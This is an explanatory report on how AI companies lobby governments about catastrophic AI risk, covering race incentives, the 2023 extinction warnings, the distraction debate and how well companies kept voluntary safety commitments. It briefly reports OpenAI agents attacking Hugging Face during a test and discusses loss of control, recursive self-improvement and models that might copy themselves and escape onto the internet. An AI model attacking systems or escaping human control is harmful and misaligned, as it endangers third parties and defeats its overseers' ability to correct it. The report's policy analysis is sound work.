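# How AI companies argue to governments about advanced AI risk, and what governments have done

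## What AI companies ask of governments, and two meanings of near-term risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies lobby governments over trade, taxes and the wording of rules, much as other companies do. Several also tell governments that their own products could cause mass death or very large damage, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI that escapes human control. Since 2023 their leaders have asked for laws because of these risks, made voluntary commitments (public promises that no law enforces) and sometimes opposed the bills that legislators then wrote.

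### The companies, the governments and the channels between them

Frontier developers make the most capable general-purpose models of their time, known as frontier models. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Other firms have overlapping interests. Nvidia has a direct stake in export rules because it sells the chips on which developers train their models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $790,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, more than OpenAI's for-profit entity did, Axios (2025) reported. Trade groups represent many firms at once. The partners of Chamber of Progress include OpenAI and Apple, according to Bloomberg Government.

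The White House can issue executive orders and make agreements with companies, while Congress can pass national laws. US states legislate where Congress has not. The European Commission drafts European Union law and supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Two technical bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, test models for dangerous abilities.

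Companies have several ways to reach these bodies:

- Testimony puts a company's claims on the public record, where legislators can question them.
- Written submissions respond to a particular proposal and can change its wording.
- Registered lobbying buys regular contact with lawmakers and officials, including the chance to offer them draft text.
- Election spending affects who will vote on the bills.
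- Public essays reach voters and journalists, and can make an idea respectable before any bill contains it.
- Voluntary commitments give a government something to announce quickly, and may later serve as the model for a law or as an argument against one.
- Private briefings let officials learn of a model's abilities before the public does, though outsiders cannot check what the company told them.

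AI companies are spending more on lobbying. Fortune (2026) reported that six large AI and technology companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Some of the companies' political money supports regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that all of the money is on the side of no regulation. Anthropic, which wants binding rules, gave $40 million to the political group Public First Action, according to Earle (2026), *Anthropic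 splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, while a group with links to OpenAI spent against a candidate whom Public First Action had helped.

### Why a developer might ask for rules

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, explains why a company that wants to be careful may not manage it without a law. Safety work takes time and money. If the first company to market gains the most, a company can get ahead by cutting safety work, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. Drug companies also compete to reach the market first, but this has not led to a race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces have raised the minimum standard a company must meet to compete. They cite Microsoft, which asked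 for regulation of facial recognition in 2018.

An example with invented numbers makes the problem exact. Companies A and B compete for a market worth 100 points, and each must either slow down or race. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one races, it takes 90 points and leaves 10. A catastrophe would wipe out everything for both. Its probability is 10% if both slow down, 30% if one races and 50% if both do. Multiplying each company's share by the chance that no catastrophe happens gives its expected payoff:

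| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 45, B 45 | A 7, B 63 |
| A races | A 63, B 7 | A 25, B 25 |

If B slows down, A gets 63 by racing and 45 by slowing. If B races, A gets 25 by racing and 7 by slowing. A therefore gains 18 points by racing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both race and get 25 each, although each would get 45 if both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to slow down does not help, because each company still gains 18 points by breaking its promise.

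Suppose that a government fines any company that races. If inspectors catch every violation, a fine of more than 18 points makes slowing down always the better choice, and both companies end up better off without paying it. The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, a fine of 30 points averages out to 15, and racing is still the better choice. The fine would have to exceed 36 points to change that.

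The table includes only the two companies. A catastrophe would also harm people who own no share of the market, so the public might want more caution than even the companies' best joint outcome provides.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a fuller version with three companies. It covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Following a published scenario, it assumes that racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut that probability to about 4%. One company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. These results rest on assumed figures, so they illustrate incentives and are not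 forecasts.

Whether companies face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how large the danger is to the companies themselves. If the probability of catastrophe in the example rises to 60% when one company races and 80% when both do, racing against a company that slows down yields 36 points, less than the 45 from slowing down too. Neither company then gains by breaking a mutual slowdown, even without a fine. But if B races, A does better by racing (10 points) than by slowing down (4), so each company will do what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same pattern in a model of two firms that adjust their speed over time. Low risk leads to racing, high risk leads to restraint, and in between either can last. In the simpler game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), mutual caution becomes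 stable once a company that always cuts corners has about a 52% chance of losing everything, but mutual corner-cutting also stays stable until that chance reaches about 92%. An executive can therefore sincerely believe that the race is very dangerous and keep racing because they expect competitors to do the same.

The case for an enforced rule also assumes that arriving first brings an advantage. Askell and colleagues conceded that it may not, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The case weakens as that advantage shrinks.

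Companies might try to solve the problem by agreeing with each other to pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explained why US antitrust law is an obstacle. Courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, without weighing the reasons for them, and a joint pause looks like such an agreement. The commitments, verification and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed. If Congress instead ordered every developer to stop at a given danger level, most of the legal problem would disappear, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy.

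A company may also want rules because they hurt its rivals. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors", the former US diplomat James Andrew Lewis said in Earle's report. Regulation that serves the regulated companies instead of the public is called regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. The request alone is weak evidence of motive, because a company caught in the dilemma and a company that hopes to shut out competitors would both ask for a binding rule.

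### Two meanings of "near-term"

"Near-term risk" can mean harm that AI already causes, such as biased loan decisions, or severe harm that the speaker expects within months or a few years, such as an AI-run attack on vital infrastructure. Listeners can check claims about present harm against the record, but they can judge a forecast only by the reasoning behind it.

Researchers had already criticized the phrase before the current debate. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers used it to mean four separate things at once: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme. *Views on AI aren't binary*, a 2023 paper on the divide between the two camps, objected to the label even for present harms, because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and calling them "near-term" can imply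 that people who work on them are short-sighted.

A text can move from present harm to predicted harm within a paragraph, as Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier* does. Amodei discussed an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Amodei then forecast that in 6–12 months, such a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast was explicitly based on future agents being more capable while behaving about as badly. The incident is good evidence of the bad behavior, but much weaker evidence of how fast capabilities will grow or how well defenders will have prepared by then.

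An earlier essay, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), does the same thing less openly. It says "the risks are clearly here" and argues that disclosure rules are no longer enough. But by its own account, only the cyber risk had arrived, and even that was mainly about what a new model could do rather than damage it had done. Biological risks "may soon follow", and AI acting outside human control "may not be far behind". The proposed rules cover all of these. Amodei argues for acting early because Congress can take several years to pass a law, by which time the technology will have changed beyond recognition. This is a serious argument for legislating on a forecast, and it is stronger when the speaker is explicit that the risks are predicted.

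The distinction affects how governments respond. Courts and regulators can deal with existing harm by finding the victims and the company responsible. If an event could kill thousands of people, a government will want the power to act before there are any victims, and must then decide how much evidence it needs to do so.

### Five ways to frame the danger

Framing is the choice of which risk to stress, what to compare it with, and how soon to say it will come. Companies and their employees repeatedly use five framings when they address governments, and each favors different policies.

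Human extinction is the most sweeping risk. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Such a warning conveys the stakes but gives a legislator little idea of what to test or forbid. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also notes that some writers use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposes keeping "existential" mainly for extinction. A disaster that killed a million people, for example, would be catastrophic but far short of extinction.

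People cite the race with China to argue both against restraint and for tighter government control. Axios reported that US developers and policymakers fear China would take the lead if the US slowed down alone. Amodei cites the same rivalry to argue for limits on chip exports. The June essay compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

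Warnings about misuse are about people using AI as a weapon, especially for cyberattacks and biological attacks. These warnings are the easiest to turn into rules, because testers can measure whether a model finds software flaws or helps design a pathogen. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Amodei expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage than cyber risks, because biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

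Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Companies increasingly connect it with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might make loss of control more likely. According to Felstead, the company reasons that rare faults in today's models could compound as those models build their successors. This danger arises inside the company, possibly before it releases anything, so an inspection at the point of sale could come too late.

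The most reassuring comparison is with products that governments already regulate. Amodei likens AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly, and takes the US Federal Aviation Administration as a model. The comparison implies that the product will stay legal and that inspectors know what to look for. Askell and colleagues doubted the second point in 2019, because neither companies nor regulators had much ability to measure the expected harm of an AI system. Drugs are also an awkward precedent because Amodei, in the same essay, complains that drug approval typically takes 7–8 years and asks regulators to speed it up. He also expects that the comparison may stop fitting, perhaps soon, when the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes.

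### What governments can do in response

Disclosure is the weakest binding response. A transparency law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but does not let the state block a model. It does not change the payoffs in the two-company example. Disclosure can still help where each company would slow down if it could see the other slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities until they deploy them.

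Mandatory pre-release testing goes further. A government agency or private assessor checks a model for dangerous abilities before the developer offers it to users. Laws that require this testing often apply only to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations, called a compute threshold, which spares smaller developers. Some proposals add embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company with employee-like access and can examine a model during training as well as after it. Testing produces evidence, but a developer may still be free to release a model that does badly on the tests.

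A power to block release removes that freedom and much of the reward for releasing an unsafe model first. Amodei would limit this power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that speeds up those dangers, with protection against political favoritism. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 to require models to pass evaluations before deployment. Unless the law also covers internal use, a company could still use a blocked model to build the next one.

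The strongest response is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. By November 2026 both leading US developers were asking for something of the kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders wanted developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes. Gan's model suggests that rules about safety work alone might not be enough. Making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54% if they keep racing, compared with about 4% under the common rule on research. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions about how quickly safety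 research produces results, which nobody has measured.

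## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the charge that they distracted from present harms

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. Over the next four months, a nonprofit, the heads of three leading AI companies and a large group of scientists told governments that more powerful systems could cause a catastrophe. Critics replied within days that these warnings drew attention away from harm AI was already causing.

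### From a pause letter to a dated forecast

The first warning came from outside the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months. The signatories, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outsiders auditing compliance. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm. They set no date for a catastrophe, and they raised concerns about propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization" in the same paragraph. More than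 31,000 people eventually signed.

No leading developer paused. When Amodei called for a slowdown in 2026, he still held that a pause had made little sense in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the pause before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. According to Hendrix's (2023) *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman thought the letter had the wrong frame because audits and safety standards mattered more than "a calendar clock pause". He asked whether everyone would pause for another six months after the first six. He added that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and did not plan to in the next six months. The requested pause would therefore have done little to delay that project.

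Altman instead proposed a licensing system to the senators. A new federal agency would license any effort above a certain level of capability, and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, rather than for what models could do at the time. He said getting there "may take a long time".

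Altman was also vague about the danger. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied about jobs, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said, without mentioning extinction, that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways.

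Some at the hearing opposed the licensing idea. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and to leave the underlying technology alone. She worried that a new agency would delay action on "real risks right now". Senator Josh Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they supervise, and proposed letting injured people sue. Altman warned against rules that OpenAI could cope with but a smaller company could not, and said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus, who favored an agency, agreed with him and also warned of regulatory capture.

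Six days later, Altman was more explicit in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that within ten years AI systems might conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They mentioned "the possibility of existential risk" and proposed an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would inspect, audit and restrict any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. They thought stopping development was unrealistic because it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

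The best-known warning of 2023 was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on May 30. It was a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. No Meta executive signed. The statement did not specify when or how AI might cause extinction, or propose any policy. The organizers kept it short so that experts who took the danger seriously could find out how many others did.

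On the day the statement appeared, Goudarzi (2023) asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why AI's makers would release and keep improving a technology they fear so much. Goudarzi wrote that people can slow or stop AI, unlike a tsunami.

Amodei addressed that question in July when he testified before the same Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) gives three answers: the benefits would be very large, an American withdrawal would hand the technology to adversaries, and developing the best protections against powerful AI often requires powerful AI. None of these shows that a slower pace would be worse if everyone could be held to it.

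The rest of the testimony was far more specific than anything the companies had told Congress before. Amodei sorted the risks into three periods. The first risks, already present or imminent, were bias, privacy violations and misinformation. The second, "two to three years" away, was large-scale destruction through misused science, above all biology. The third, further off and undated, was a threat to humanity as a whole. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that are hard to find in textbooks or on Google. Existing models could supply some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models in two to three years would supply all of them unless developers added safeguards.

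To support his view of progress, he also said that the number of chips used to train a model was rising two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates imply that the effective computation behind the largest models grows about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 400 times in two years. Predicting from this growth in inputs that models could help make a biological weapon requires a further assumption, that more computation would let models complete the steps they still failed at. Anthropic shared the details of its study only in private briefings, so outsiders could not judge that assumption.

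Amodei asked for tighter security along the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to finished models, and for a law requiring new models to pass safety tests before release. He also wanted funding for the science of testing, which he said was in its infancy, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology oversee the work. He conceded that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. Days earlier, Anthropic and six other companies had promised the White House that they would voluntarily do some testing of this kind.

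Blumenthal responded by calling again for a new agency. The Washington Times (2023) reported him saying that the biological danger might arrive even sooner than two years, and that "it's not even the future, it's here and now". Amodei had carefully distinguished the present from his forecast in his testimony, but Blumenthal was no longer making that distinction by the end of the hearing.

Congress did not create the agency. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) described as worlds away from his 2023 testimony. In Britain, *Big bang, low bar* recounts how the question of existential risk reached 10 Downing Street. The government then held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

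### The distraction objection

The most pointed reply to the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. The first item in the letter's first footnote is "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, dated March 31, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter's use of their concerns. They agreed with some of what it recommended, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations.

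They objected in part to the focus on hypothetical risks. They attributed it to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and wrote that longtermism "ignores the actual harms" of systems already in use. The harms they listed were the exploitation of workers and the taking of data to build products, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the people affected to have a say, including immigrants subjected to "digital border walls", workers traumatized by filtering chatbots' outputs, and artists whose work companies had used for profit.

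The other part of the complaint was that people who imagine a powerful digital mind may blame the machine for what its makers chose to do. Gebru and her co-authors wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products produce. This complaint would hold even if the public had unlimited attention, because a newspaper could run a story on biased software next to every story on extinction and still leave readers thinking that AI acts by itself.

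Others argued more bluntly that the warnings drew attention away from present harms. In May, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that dwelling on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice" to the people and the planet that AI affects today, and pointed to the water and energy that data centers consume. In June, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

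*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) responded to *Nature*'s editorial. Huw Price is a former academic director of the University of Cambridge's center on existential risk, and Matthew Connelly was then its director. They found it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They used commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a rough upper limit on the risk that could be ignored. Even at those odds, an event that killed all eight billion people would have an expected toll of 800 lives. They wrote that *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have shown that the risk from AI was so low.

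The aviation comparison is a good reason not to dismiss the risk. It is less useful for deciding how much attention the risk should get, because the same arithmetic would make almost any imaginable route to extinction look important. The critics' complaint was that attention is limited. Although a person can worry about both extinction and present harms, a Senate committee has limited time for hearings and has to choose which subjects to cover.

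The warnings of 2023 give some evidence for and against the charge. OpenAI's May post came close to what the critics feared. Altman and his co-authors acknowledged that society must also deal with the risks of existing AI, but they compared those risks to those of other internet technologies and thought existing approaches seemed appropriate. They wanted to exempt models below the threshold from licenses and audits so as not to "water down the focus" on superintelligence. If governments had adopted that plan as written, the new authority would have had little to do with biased hiring software or surveillance. Amodei's broader testing plan put national security first, but its tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that the world had to deal with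 misinformation and malicious use as well as the threat to human existence.

The senators did not seem distracted from present harms at their May hearing. Blumenthal opened with disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment and fraud, and called the loss of jobs perhaps his biggest nightmare. Hawley, who asked all three witnesses about the pause letter, listed the harms as lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behavior and opinions, and damaged elections. Near the end, Altman remarked approvingly that they had spent most of the day on current risks, and Marcus noted that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks". A single hearing held two weeks before the extinction statement is weak evidence about what happened afterward, but it does show that legislators could hear about a proposed halt to AI training and still spend their time on jobs and elections.

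### What experiments have found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested the claim about attention. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not change their hypotheses to fit the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were about different dangers.

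People who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. If talk of extinction crowded out present harms, their concern about those harms should have fallen. Across the experiments, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Gilardi told the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, that public debate should not be "either-or".

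The experiments are good evidence against the idea that one worry pushes another out of a reader's mind. But a participant can report strong concern about every item in a questionnaire without having to choose between them. Legislators, whom the experiments did not test, have limited hearing time, staff and money, and newspaper editors and research funders face similar limits. Reading a few headlines in one sitting is also much less exposure than months of coverage in which famous scientists and chief executives repeat the same warning. And the experiments measured what people worried about, so they leave open whether talk of powerful machines shifts blame from companies to their products.

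Surveys of officials cannot easily fill this gap. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, but ChatGPT arrived between the two waves, so nobody could attribute a change in opinion to the extinction warnings alone. A better design would assign officials at random to read different texts, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) did with AI experts. Those experts read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or, for comparison, a *Wired* article about preventing the malicious use of AI that did not mention existential risk. Researchers could repeat this procedure with legislative staff and then have them divide a fixed budget or a day of hearings among several risks, which would test the distraction claim on people who help shape policy.

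Research on the public has since turned to whether extinction warnings lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that the warnings have not produced lasting public engagement, because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and reported that concern rises when messages deal with closer harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They work for campaign and policy organizations that want to mobilize the public, which could bias them but also gives them a reason to find out which messages work. If they are right, the extinction warnings influenced the public less than the critics feared, and companies that want popular support for strict rules would do better to talk about jobs.

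All of this rests on few studies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (March 2026), which surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk, noted that comparatively little research had examined how people change their views after hearing the arguments for existential risk. People who choose to attend such a talk are unlikely to resemble legislators.

### How the biological forecast turned out

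The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. He forecast a substantial risk that models without adequate safeguards could supply every missing step. He did not predict an attack, so the absence of one does not refute his forecast.

Slightly earlier than he had predicted, developers began to report something close to the danger he had described. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training who was trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found rapid progress, reporting in December 2025 that leading models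 had overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

These reports support the direction of the forecast and roughly its timing, but they do not establish that any model could supply all the missing steps. "We cannot rule it out" is a reason for caution, but a company may say it either because its models have become dangerous or because its tests have become too easy for them. An attacker who gets good advice on a failed experiment must also still obtain materials and do the work by hand. Amodei's own June 2026 essay, written with a month of the original window left, still treated serious biological risks as something to come.

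Nobody outside the companies and a few government offices can settle the matter, because Anthropic never published the list of steps that its 2023 study examined. A direct test would measure how much further novices got using a model with its safeguards removed than a group using only the internet. Testers can do this with harmless organisms, but would then have to judge how well the results apply to dangerous ones.

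## The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 and how well companies kept them

In July 2023, days before Amodei's Senate testimony, seven AI companies made safety promises to the White House. Sixteen companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All of these promises were voluntary, so the companies' later conduct is the main evidence of how far governments can rely on what developers promise.

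### What the companies promised

EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the first signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight others, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies made eight promises. They would red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses. They would share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that would let a thief run them. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognize AI-made audio and images, and publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. They would also study harms such as bias, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. According to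 *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, the White House said independent experts would do part of the testing.

The promises had no deadlines and would last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. At first they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which left out GPT-4. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each signing company's best existing model. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls a key design flaw.

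The Seoul promises went further. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, explaining how it measures severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. The UK government, which hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, announced that the companies had also agreed to "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". None of the White House promises had included a duty to stop. The signatories came from several continents and included Mistral AI, Samsung, G42 and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Others joined later, bringing the total to 20, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. Each company would set its own risk thresholds, and no government gained the power to enforce them.

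At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### How a company's safety framework works

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached certain levels of ability. The policy's rules on chemical and biological weapons are an example.

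The first part is a capability threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, a model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

The company then tests whether the model can do this. From October 2024, Anthropic required itself to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, so doubt counted against the model. But when it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it cannot argue strongly that the risk is either low or high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

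If the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, it must add safeguards. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that block dangerous content in users' requests and the model's answers. Others include checks on who gets fuller access, rewards for finding ways around the classifiers, and stronger protection against theft of the weights.

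Finally, the company must stop if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Opus 4 came out, calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Anthropic considered its protection adequate and released Opus 4, so this promise never forced a pause.

Anthropic also wrote the standard it had to meet. Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month that Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards. It no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals the weights. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but if an outside regulator had set the standard, Anthropic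 would have had to persuade the regulator before the requirement changed.

### What the compliance studies found

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the promises' own wording, and answered them for all 16 signatories. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 cases and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Unclear wording in the promises was a main cause of the disagreements.

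The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. Results also differed greatly from promise to promise:

| Promise | What the 16 companies could show |
|---|---|
| Red-team models | Two had tested for every type of risk listed |
| Share information about risks | Two shared non-public information with the US government |
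| Protect model weights | Average score 17%; eleven companies scored zero |
| Reward outside reports of flaws | Average score 34%; eight companies scored zero |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | Average score 92%, though many made no such models |
| Report publicly on models | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Study harms to society | Two showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources |
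| Support work on major social problems | None showed support for helping citizens understand AI |

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies roughly 40%. The Forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies keep their promises, so membership may have raised their scores. But its members are also the companies that build the most advanced models, and some of the promises, such as protecting model weights, made little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models.

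These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets zero, though it may have good reason to keep its defenses secret. Only the commitment to public reporting required companies to publish anything. The scoring could also be generous. Meta received credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

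The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has more recent evidence. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas gathered up to June 3. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies did worst on planning for extreme risks from future systems, where no company scored above D+ and six of the nine failed.

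This index also relies mainly on public information, so unpublished work mostly counts as missing. The institute sent the companies a survey to fill some of the gaps, and five of the nine answered. It could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that their official reports were true, so exaggerated claims may count as real.

The experts judged companies by general safety standards, so the grades do not directly measure whether companies kept their commitments. The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's own views. The institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, something no company promised at Seoul.

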